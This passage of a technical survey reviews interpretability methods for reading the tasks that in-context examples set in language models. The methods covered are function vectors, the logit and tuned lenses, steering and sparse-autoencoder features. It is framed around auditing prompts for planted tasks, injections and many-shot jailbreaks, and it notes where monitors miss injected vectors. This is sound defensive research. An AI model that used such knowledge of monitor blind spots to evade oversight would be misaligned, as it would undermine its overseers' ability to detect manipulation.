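Examples don't all count equally, though. The pair "cut → cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", whereas "go → went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous like this. In one set of past-tense prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples in normal runs, but 32% when the team blocked information from passing between examples.

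An auditor can use this to trace a suspicious task back to the demonstrations that set it. It is also a reason not to judge a prompt by what most of its demonstrations show. The main experiments used three to ten examples, with a preliminary check at 20, so the additive pattern may not hold in prompts as long as a many-shot jailbreak.

A single example can also contradict the rest. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had four models infer a rule from a set of examples, such as which arithmetic operation they used, and corrupted one example to follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B.

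Linear probes detected both rules, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed almost no preference for either until the late layers, where both gained probability. A probe in the middle layers could therefore detect a planted rule without showing whether the model will follow it.

### When tasks are hard to tell apart

Most of these readings distinguish tasks that look quite different. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song et al., 2025) instead used two sets of tasks, with similar inputs within each set. In one set, the model had to output the first noun, verb or other specified part of speech in a sentence. In the other, it had to apply a logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to two five-digit binary numbers. Each set had six tasks plus a "null" class with random answers.

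Task decodability is measured from the model's state just before the answer. For each prompt, the method finds the ten most similar states from other prompts and predicts the task by majority vote. The score is the share of correct predictions, taken at the layer where the tasks separate best.

Llama-3.1-8B was generally more accurate on tasks that were easier to decode, as were larger Llama and Gemma models. AND, OR and nouns formed clear clusters. XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the null class, and the model did poorly on them. Because of this overlap, an auditor could mistake a prompt that sets one of these tasks for a prompt that sets none.

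Decodability and accuracy can also diverge. The table shows Han and colleagues' averages with four examples per prompt. "Added prompting" means extra text that helps the model infer the task.

| Condition | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary operations: decodability | Binary operations: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
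| First 10 layers retrained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers retrained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Added prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

With added prompting, the part of speech became almost perfectly decodable, but the model still gave the right word only about a third of the time. For binary operations, retraining the last ten layers raised accuracy by 40 points. Decodability stayed the same and could hardly have changed, since the team measured it in an earlier layer. The model had become better at using the encoding it already had. The decodability score also depends on which alternatives the researcher includes, so a high score among six tasks doesn't guarantee that the method would recognise the task among thousands.

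Tasks outside the candidate list may cause a different problem. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of biased dice, where the task is to work out which die produced the rolls. For dice seen in training, the internal state was close to a weighted average of learned task vectors, and the weights roughly matched the probability of each die given the rolls so far. For new dice, the models relied on directions nearly perpendicular to the space those vectors span, but only if the training data contained enough different dice.

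If large language models work the same way as the small models, a readout that measures only the directions of known tasks could miss a new one. The evidence for large models is weaker. Yan and colleagues report that task encodings cluster in the middle layers of 12 pretrained models, and that in one chat model, the weights on different personas tracked the evidence in the prompt. This supports blended task vectors, but the evidence for a separate space for new tasks comes mainly from the small models.

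### Several tasks in one prompt

Blends also occur when a prompt contains examples of several tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama-3 70B with addition examples whose answers were in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 of each in random order. For the query "91 + 83", the model assigned 52% probability to one form of the right answer and between 11% and 22% to each of the other three.

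In the smaller Llama-3 8B, the task vector from a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to the mix. Injecting the average of two single-task vectors into a prompt without examples made both tasks' answers likely. However, irrelevant outputs were also more likely than with a real mixed prompt, so averaging doesn't fully explain the effect.

A classifier that outputs one label would miss such a mixture. If a planted task had 20% of the probability, the classifier might report only the user's task, although the model would start on the planted one in about a fifth of runs with ordinary random sampling. An auditor would need a weight for each candidate task, and those weights would apply only before the answer starts. Xiong and colleagues observed that after the first token, the model tends to continue with one task and drop the others.

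When a prompt chains several tasks, they have to be read at several positions. Li and colleagues tested prompts whose answers combined different tasks, such as giving an antonym, then a capital city, then a French translation. The state at the colon before the answer transferred only the first task. To transfer a later one, the team had to copy the state at the comma just before that part of the answer onto the matching comma in a prompt without examples. This produced the right next item in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. Copying the colon's state onto the comma instead worked less than 1% of the time, and neither method helped much with the items after that.

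If longer tasks behave similarly, a reading taken before an agent starts to summarise an email might not reveal that the agent will forward the email afterwards. The reading may still contain a trace of the later task, since the antonym vector differed slightly depending on whether other tasks followed. It is safer to keep taking readings while the model writes.

Researchers can train one vector to hold several tasks. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) optimised a single vector to replace the instructions for up to nine tasks, and the user's message then selected one by number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no measurable loss of accuracy even with all nine. A vector made this way may not resemble anything that an ordinary prompt produces, but it shows that a single vector doesn't always correspond to a single task. The vector comes before the user's message, so a reading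 at that position could at best list the nine candidates, not identify which one the user will select.

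## Vectors that work but whose task cannot be identified

An auditor could inject an unfamiliar task vector into a harmless prompt and watch what the model does. If it starts naming capital cities, the vector presumably carries that task. Two experiments show the limits of this approach. In one, vectors changed the model's answers although a standard tool for reading activations found no trace of those answers. In the other, vectors passed the usual checks but carried a different task from the intended one.

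### Steering across templates

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) set out to explain why injected vectors sometimes fail. The study covers 12 short tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's antonym, plural or first letter. It uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "country_capital: {X} →" for capital cities.

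To extract a vector, Nadaf ran the model on 15 queries with five examples before each, then on the same queries alone, and subtracted the average states at the last token:

v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

Nadaf calls this a function vector, although the method doesn't select attention heads. Steering adds αv to the last token's state in a new prompt without examples. Nadaf tried many layers and strengths and reported the best result, which probably raises the steering scores a little.

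Each task had eight templates, which gave 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 tests in total of whether a vector from one template works in another. Most vectors transferred well. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors averaged 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on the others. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%.

Transfer depended mostly on how well a vector worked on its original template. In base Llama, the antonym vector from the template "{X} has the opposite meaning of" reached only 10% on its own template, while the best one reached 92%. Across the six models, accuracy on the original template correlated with transfer accuracy at 0.80 to 0.93. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, the cosine similarity between the vectors from two templates explained at most 1.1 further percentage points of the variation in transfer. An auditor therefore can't assume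 that a vector will work because it closely resembles one that does.

This is a weaker test of the vectors' content than it may seem, because every template names its task in words. The capital-city vector did not need to specify the task, since the prompt already did. Base Llama gave the right capital only 8% of the time without examples and 84% of the time with five, so it knew the capitals. A vector that encoded only "answer now, in one word" might have closed much of that gap.

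### What the logit lens looked for

Nadaf then asked whether the model's activations already contained the right answer before steering. The logit lens tests this by skipping the remaining layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's scores for the next token, as seen from layer ℓ, as

scores = LayerNorm(h(ℓ) + all later updates) · W

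LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W is the model's output matrix. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = LayerNorm(h(ℓ)) · W

At the last layer there are no later updates to leave out, so the lens simply gives the model's own prediction.

Nadaf applied the lens to prompts with no examples and no injected vector. A reading counted as correct if the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf compared both the lens accuracy at the best layer and the steering accuracy with a threshold of 10%.

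| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens did not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected steering to fail in some cases where the lens could read the answer, but found only three such cases, all in Mistral models. Cases where steering worked but the lens could not read the answer were more common. With one capital-city template in base Llama, steering at layer 4 reached 88%, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

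The ratio of ten to three is less reliable than it looks. The paper defines a task as steerable if its average accuracy over the eight templates exceeds 10%, but the counts match the accuracy of the best template instead. In base Llama, for example, naming the category a word belongs to averaged 8.5% but counts as steerable because one template reached 40%. Applying the stated rule to the paper's figures gives nine cases of steering without decoding and eight of decoding without steering. Three of those eight involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase, where the lens only had to distinguish positive from negative and guessing would easily beat 10%.

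In Nadaf's detailed results, steering sometimes did worse than the lens, although Nadaf also says that it matched or beat the lens for every task on every model. In base Mistral, for example, the lens found the Spanish translation for every query, while steering produced it 92% of the time.

The two scores also measure different things. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the lens had to find it in the first token. The widest gap in the study, 100% for steering against 8.1% for the lens, was in the instruction-tuned Gemma on the first-letter task. A reply that repeated the whole word would count as successful steering there, because the word contains the letter.

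The capital-city result also has a fairly ordinary explanation. The lens did best at the last layer, where it shows the model's own prediction. Without the vector, the model rarely gave the capital, so there was little reason to expect the answer in its activations. The result shows that a vector can make the model give an answer it otherwise wouldn't, but not that the answer was already in the activations and the lens missed it.

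### Stronger decoders

An intermediate layer may also hold the answer in a form that the output matrix can't read. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked poorly on several models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens first translates the state into the form that the last layer uses:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

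They fit the matrix A and offset b for each layer so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

Nadaf used a much simpler version that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, fitted to make the state resemble the final-layer state. Unlike a full matrix, it can't mix coordinates. It closed only one of 14 gaps, raising the reading for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%. This restriction seems more likely to make the failures weaker evidence, since a less capable decoder fails more easily, though Nadaf argues that it makes them stronger evidence. On most of the models, this version read the answers slightly less well than the plain logit lens.

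The table above has ten such gaps, not 14, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The extra four probably all come from the sentiment task. For the table, Nadaf checked whether the lens favoured the right polarity, but the tuned-lens check seems to have required the first token of the answer, which is much harder to find. Reclassifying the sentiment task as unreadable in five of the six models reproduces the second set of totals exactly.

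Nadaf also trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the activations and tested it on query words it hadn't seen. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on randomly reassigned answers, to measure how well it could do without real information about the query. The first network counted as a success if it put the right answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least five percentage points.

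The network closed five of the ten gaps. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it reached 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens. The vectors contained the information in a form that the output matrix could not decode.

The other five gaps are weak evidence that the information was missing. Three involve the colours of objects, which have so few possible answers that the control did extremely well. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the control reached 98.5%, so no network could have beaten it by five points. The network also failed on tasks that could be read with the logit lens. It scored zero on plurals in both Gemma models, where the lens reached 80% and 90%. A likely reason is that almost every noun has its own plural, so the answers in the test were new to the network.

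### Reading the vector itself

Nadaf also applied the output matrix directly to the vectors. Even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of these tokens matched a correct answer to any query in the task, depending on the model. The first-letter vector in base Llama was a partial exception, since about 82% of its top tokens were single characters, though not the right letters.

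Todd and colleagues had found more readable word lists with their own method. In GPT-J, the list for the plural vector contained plural nouns, and the list for the antonym vector contained words such as "negate" and "counterpart". The list for the English-to-French vector was nonsense, but the vector still produced the right translation 44.7% of the time, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a vector because its word list is gibberish. The team then built new vectors to match only the 100 most likely words in each list. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so even a readable list leaves out most of what makes the vector work.

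Steering affected the lens readings differently across model families. In instruction-tuned Mistral, injecting the object-colour vector raised the lens's accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, the readings barely changed on the tasks where steering worked but the lens had failed. For capital cities in base Llama, the lens's accuracy never exceeded 7.8%. Nadaf suggests that Mistral's vectors write the answer into the activations in readable form, while the vectors in the other two families change how later layers process the query. The division isn't strict, because the capital-city vector hardly changed the readings in Mistral either.

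The Llama figure needs another explanation. If the steered model usually began its reply with the right capital, the lens would have to show it at the last layer. Perhaps the capital usually came a few tokens later, which the steering score allows. Or the lens test may have used the wrong form of the token, such as one without a leading space. Nadaf's comparison doesn't rule out either possibility, so the evidence for two separate mechanisms is tentative.

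### Would a classifier find the task?

Nadaf rightly warns that monitoring tools based on the model's vocabulary could miss an injected vector. This doesn't show that a classifier trained on known tasks would fail, and Nadaf didn't train one. Nadaf used the lens to look for "Paris", the answer to one query, whereas an auditor wants to know that the task is naming capitals. Decoding a task in Han and colleagues' sense doesn't require knowing the answer. The readings before steering also came from prompts without examples, so they couldn't reveal an encoding that examples had induced.

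Prompts with examples look more promising. When Hendel and colleagues applied the output matrix to task vectors from LLaMA 13B, the top ten words included "capital" and "cities" for the capital-city task and "English" for translation from French, though none of these words had appeared in the prompts. In LLaMA 7B, they made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy queries, and the vectors for each task formed a distinct cluster, which should allow a classifier to identify the task, at least among tasks it was trained on.

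Lens readings can also be useful when nobody can interpret them. Belrose and colleagues detected prompt injections from how the tuned lens's predictions changed across layers, often with near-perfect accuracy, though this method doesn't reveal the injected task.

### A vector for the wrong task

The other experiment comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, which gave Llama-3.2-3B examples that shift a month by a fixed number, k. With k = 3, March becomes June and April becomes July, so the answer for February is May. The post extracted a vector for each k from 0 to 11 using Todd and colleagues' method, then repeated this with examples from smaller sets of months. The number of examples stayed the same, so the prompts became more repetitive.

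All the vectors passed three checks. For competence, the team tested whether the model could do the task with the examples in the prompt. The weakest shift in any set scored 38%, compared with an average of 8% without examples. For stability, they extracted each vector twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions had cosine similarities of about 0.98 or more. For average effect, they injected the vectors into prompts without examples. Even with the worst set of vectors, average accuracy across all shifts rose from 8% to 26%.

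The problem became visible only when the team looked at the answers. For a shift of five months, the answer for February is July. With vectors from examples limited to September to December, the model almost always gave a neighbouring month instead, here January or March. The team measured this with a margin:

margin = share of correct answers − share of neighbouring months

The margin is +0.35 if 60% of the answers are correct and 25% are neighbours, and −0.94 if 1% are correct and 95% are neighbours. The averages below cover shifts of 2 to 10 months. The team left out shifts of 1 and 11, for which a neighbouring month is the correct answer, and 0, for which a neighbouring month is only one month away from the correct answer.

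| Months in the examples | Average distinct months per prompt | Competence on the weakest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

Competence was lowest for the two sets whose vectors mostly did the intended task, so an auditor who kept only the vectors with the highest competence scores would have chosen the wrong ones.

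Accuracy could still triple because it was an average over all 12 shifts. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the query, which is right for only one of the 12 shifts (a shift of zero), giving 8% accuracy. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine always failed, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 25%, close to the observed 26%. The post gives no breakdown by shift to confirm this.

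The same arithmetic contradicts the post's claim that the broken vectors completely ignore k. For a given month, any answer is correct for exactly one of the 12 shifts. If the injected vectors had the same effect for every k, average accuracy would therefore stay at 8%. Some of the vectors must still have carried information about k, probably those for the smallest shifts in either direction.

The team ruled out several simple explanations for the failure. The model itself had learned the shift from the examples, since it also applied the shift to months that weren't in them. The vectors also failed on familiar months. When the team tested the September–December vectors on just those four months, every answer was a neighbouring month. They also tried 672 combinations of vector, layer and strength for the broken vectors, and none produced a positive margin.

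It is unclear why repetition has this effect. The post suggests that a few distinct examples leave the task underdetermined, so the vector encodes a familiar task instead, but a single example such as "March → August" already rules out a neighbouring month. Alternatively, the extraction may lose the size of the shift. All 12 vectors shared a component that made up 80–95% of each, and the size of the shift was only a small correction to it.

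The team also tried Hendel and colleagues' method, but it didn't produce a working vector for the middle shifts, even with all 12 months. These results come from a forum post about one model and one family of tasks, so it is unknown whether repetitive examples cause the same problem elsewhere. The answer would matter to an auditor studying many-shot jailbreaks, whose demonstrations may also be repetitive.

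### Testing a vector against rival tasks

Both experiments show why an auditor needs to check which task an injected vector makes the model perform. The auditor lists the intended task and its most likely alternatives, chooses queries that these tasks answer differently, and counts how often the model gives each answer. The month-shift margin does this for one alternative. It needs no extra model runs because the test of average effect already provides the answers.

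To test whether Nadaf's capital-city vector carries the task, a researcher would need a prompt that doesn't name the task. The researcher could inject the vector after "France →" and count how often the model answers with the capital, the language or the currency. A harder test would use a prompt that asks for something else, such as the Spanish word for France. The model should answer "Francia" if the vector only encourages a short answer, but "Paris" should become more common if the vector carries the capital-city task.

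Todd and colleagues ran a test close to this harder version. They gave GPT-J the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x, and injected the antonym vector. The share of replies that included the antonym rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. The prompt called for a synonym, so a general push to answer can't explain the increase in antonyms. Hendel and colleagues' tests with conflicting examples provide the same kind of evidence for their task vectors.

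Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, applied a stricter version to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image in a cycle of 16 numbers, letters or binary codes. Shan took the difference between the model's states for "previous" and "next" on a number, then added it while the model was finding the letter after "i". If the difference carries the operation, the model should move from "j" towards "h". The score is

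M = log P(h) − log P(j)

To pass, a vector had to change M more than a difference between the wrong operations did, and more than 32 random directions of the same length did. Shan fixed 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations in advance and tested them in two separate rounds. Only one passed both, the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters. Most of the other 35 could not be tested in both rounds because the model did the tasks too poorly. Only 12 combinations qualified for testing in the first round and six in the second. Shan also computed a separate difference for each number, so the result doesn't show that one vector could carry the operation for every input.

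The choice of control can also change a test's result. The month-shift team set their test thresholds twice, once from randomly generated data and once from the real vectors with their k labels shuffled. In two tests, the threshold from random data was about 150 times lower than the one from shuffled vectors, and in another it was 100 times higher. Shuffled vectors are the better control because they keep the structure of the real ones.

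A test against named rival tasks can still miss a task that nobody thought to name. The month-shift team added the neighbouring month as a rival only after reading the model's answers. An auditor should therefore also report how many answers fit none of the named tasks, and read a sample of those answers.

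## Splitting task vectors into sparse-autoencoder features

Injecting a task vector and testing it against rival tasks shows an auditor what the vector does, but not what it consists of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might show the vector's components. An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as opposites or French text. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to split task vectors into features, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model with 18 layers.

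### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, they compute

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder calculates one number for each feature, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, for example all those below a threshold. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, then adds up the results and the bias b_dec. If only features 3 and 7 are active, with values 2 and 5, then x̂ = 2d₃ + 5d₇ + b_dec. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ stays close to x while few features are active.

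This training needs only activations recorded on ordinary text, with no labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained each Gemma 1 SAE on about 150 million tokens of web text. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features match the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

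### Why a task vector doesn't split cleanly

Kharlapenko and colleagues built each task vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts for one task. When they passed these vectors through an SAE, more than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The reconstructed vectors also triggered the task noticeably less well than the originals.

They attribute this partly to the averaging. The SAE learned from individual states, and an average of many states may not resemble any of them. Suppose a feature's value before σ is 4 in one prompt and −6 in another. The feature is active in the first prompt, but its average is −1, so σ removes it. A feature that responds to the arrow format would be active in every prompt and remain active after averaging, though it carries no information about the task.

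The team also tried inference-time optimisation, which skips the encoder and searches directly for a small set of features that best rebuilds the vector. This couldn't preserve the vector's effect with few features either. Both methods are designed to reproduce the whole vector, including the parts that don't matter for the task.

Another option is to train an SAE on averages from the start. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, did this for conversations, averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn. In one example, a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. But when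 the judge had to use the features to identify the right turn among ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Der and colleagues didn't apply the method to task vectors, which average over prompts rather than over the tokens of one turn.

### Cleaning the vector

Kharlapenko and colleagues' solution, task vector cleaning, keeps the features that help the model do the task. It works as follows:

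1. Run the task vector through the encoder to get a starting weight for each feature. Together these weights are θ.
2. Decode θ into a new vector and add it at the arrow in 24 prompts that contain a query but no examples.
3. Measure how well the model predicts the right answers, and adjust θ to reduce the loss below.
4. Repeat until the number of non-zero weights has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

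The loss is

L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The first term is the average negative log-probability of the right answer. If the vector raises the probability of "slow" from 20% to 60%, this term falls from 1.61 to 0.51 for that query. The second term is an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. With λ = 0.01, a feature with weight 10 adds 0.1 to the loss, so keeping it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than 0.1. For Gemma 1 2B, the procedure takes 100 to 200 rounds, or about 40 seconds, per task.

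Across Gemma 1 2B, two Gemma 2 models and Microsoft's Phi-3, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving, and often improving, the vector's effect on the loss. The improvement is useful for steering but complicates reading, because the surviving features are enough to trigger the task but their weights may differ from those the examples produced.

### Features for doing a task and for noticing it

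Many of the surviving features activate just before a task is completed, and Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution features. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature activates on "and", where an opposite is likely to come next. A feature for translation into English activates on the opening bracket in "joie de vivre (joy of life)".

The team later found a second type, task-detection features, which activate on the token that completes the task, such as "cold" in "hot and cold". The table shows how each type's total activation divides among the tokens of prompts with examples.

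| Token type | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.00% |
| Output of an example | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input of an example | 3.20% | 3.22% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| Opening instruction | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The opening instruction was a generic phrase such as "Follow the pattern:", which doesn't specify a task, so the zeros for it don't show that these features are inactive on written instructions in general.

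To test whether a single execution feature can trigger a task, the team added individual features at the arrow in prompts without examples. Most features substantially helped only one task. The main exceptions were features for closely related tasks, especially translation. Translation from English into different languages relies on a shared feature for switching to a foreign language, plus another feature for the target language. Detection features were similarly specific when the team added them to the output of a made-up example.

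The heatmap of these results makes the separation look cleaner than it was. For each task, the team rescaled the scores so that the best feature scored 1, however small its effect. They then set scores below 0.2 to zero and left out the weakest features. The unfiltered results show a few strong features per task and many others with weaker, less specific effects.

Overriding a task would require subtracting features rather than adding them. The team subtracted execution features at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples, choosing a strength for each feature that lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on some task. Subtracting features was much less task-specific than adding them, and even features without a clear link to any task lowered accuracy considerably. An auditor who subtracts the antonym feature to block antonyms might therefore disrupt other tasks too.

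### How the features work together

Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted an existing circuit-tracing method to see how detection leads to execution. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and each node in their circuits is one feature on one type of token, such as the antonym feature on arrows. They used gradients to estimate each node's effect on the answers, kept the nodes with the largest effects and set the others to zero. Setting a feature to zero is less disruptive than setting a whole attention head to zero, because most SAE features are already inactive on any given token.

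They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all candidate nodes removed. If performance is 10 in the whole model, 0 without the nodes and 6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.6. The circuits reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 with about 500 nodes. When the team removed nodes only in layers 11 and 12, they needed to keep just 10 to 60. The circuits covered only layers 10 to 17 because the gradient estimates were less reliable in earlier layers. The circuits therefore leave out much of the initial processing of the examples.

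Next, the team removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, and measured the effect on the other tasks. Most were largely unaffected, except, again, for related tasks, such as different translations, or naming the language of a person and of a place. This result is more encouraging for overriding than the subtraction test, but the intervention is much larger, because disabling a task usually required removing several hundred nodes.

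The team also removed the strongest detection feature for each task and measured the corresponding execution feature one layer later. Its activation fell substantially for most tasks, which supports the idea that detection features help activate execution features. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Detection of the profession task may be divided among several narrow features, such as one for journalists, so removing the strongest leaves the others in place. The verb task has a clear detection feature, which activates in phrases such as "by sending", so its weak link is harder to explain. The team kept attention patterns fixed, so the test excluded any effect that detection features have by changing those patterns.

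### What an auditor could use

Cleaning requires correct input-output pairs, and an auditor who has those usually knows the task already. A hidden instruction usually provides no pairs, but a prompt with many demonstrations does. The auditor could clean a vector on those pairs and inspect the surviving features without first identifying the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't try this, and it would be difficult with a many-shot jailbreak because the answers are much longer than those in their experiments.

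For an unknown task, the auditor could instead run the encoder on the model's state at each token of the suspicious prompt and check whether any known execution or detection features are active. The averaging problem doesn't arise because these are individual states, like those the SAE was trained on. The study covers 23 tasks, all simple, such as changing a verb's tense or picking the first of four items. A useful catalogue of features would have to include tasks that attackers set, such as forwarding private emails.

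False alarms are likely because the features also activate in ordinary text. The antonym feature activates in a passage about "both import and domestic" models, though the passage doesn't ask for opposites. Its activation suggests only that an opposite is a likely next word. Some labels are also vague. The detection feature for countries activates on "Bulgaria" in a news report, so its activation doesn't show whether a prompt asks for a landmark's country or just mentions countries.

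Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several competing features for the same task, so an auditor who finds one of them may still be unable to cancel the task with it.

### SAE features against plain probes

An auditor who has labelled examples can train a linear probe directly on the activations, without an SAE. In a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two approaches for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, for example because they asked for synonyms of the words in a harmful request.

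The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used only a few SAE features did worse there, although those with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data. The team had expected the SAE probes to do better on the new data because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Part of the reason they did worse is that SAEs lose information. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered a probe's score by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data.

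SAEs did help the team find a flaw in their dataset. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the plain probe too. Partly because of these results, they decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions across a wider range of datasets. Simple methods also matched SAEs at finding accidental patterns and poor labels. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative method.

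Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to the DeepMind post that probing is a poor test of what SAEs can do. He argued that a probe restricted to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one, even if the SAE split activations perfectly into meaningful features. He preferred to test cases where a person uses the features' meanings to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He thought SAEs were most promising when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. A DeepMind researcher answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so failing at it still counts against SAEs. Another commenter doubted that such data would often be missing if people put comparable effort into creating it.

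When an auditor is looking for a familiar kind of injection, they can create labelled examples, and DeepMind's results favour a plain probe over an SAE. An auditor who doesn't know what task to look for has no labels to train a probe on, but an SAE can still suggest possibilities. The evidence against SAEs as classifiers doesn't show how good those suggestions are.

### Features that respond and features that steer

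Even when a feature has a clear meaning, changing it may not change what the model does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature activates strongly on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model keep repeating "school". Amplifying a feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

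They first apply the logit lens to each feature's direction to find the 20 words it favours. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also in this list. To get the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

output score = P(amplified) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

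Here p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked word from the list, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers and those with high output scores mostly in late ones. Few features scored high on both.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues report two to three times the score that SAEs had received in earlier work. Some of that gain came from their different test setup, because their scores were higher than the earlier study's even without the selection. In their tests, the selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. In the earlier study, describing the desired concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

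This distinction differs from the one between task-detection and task-execution features. Detection features respond to completed examples, but Kharlapenko and colleagues could also trigger tasks with them. The output score might miss an execution feature whose effect depends on the query. For example, an antonym feature should favour "slow" after "fast" and "cold" after "hot", so it may not favour any fixed list of words.

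A feature's connections to other features can help predict its effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both seem to represent the colour green, judging by the texts that activate them and the words they make more likely. When the model is asked the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changes its answer from green to red, while suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature mostly feeds into later features for colour codes, and suppressing it changes the answer when the question is about the colour code for green.

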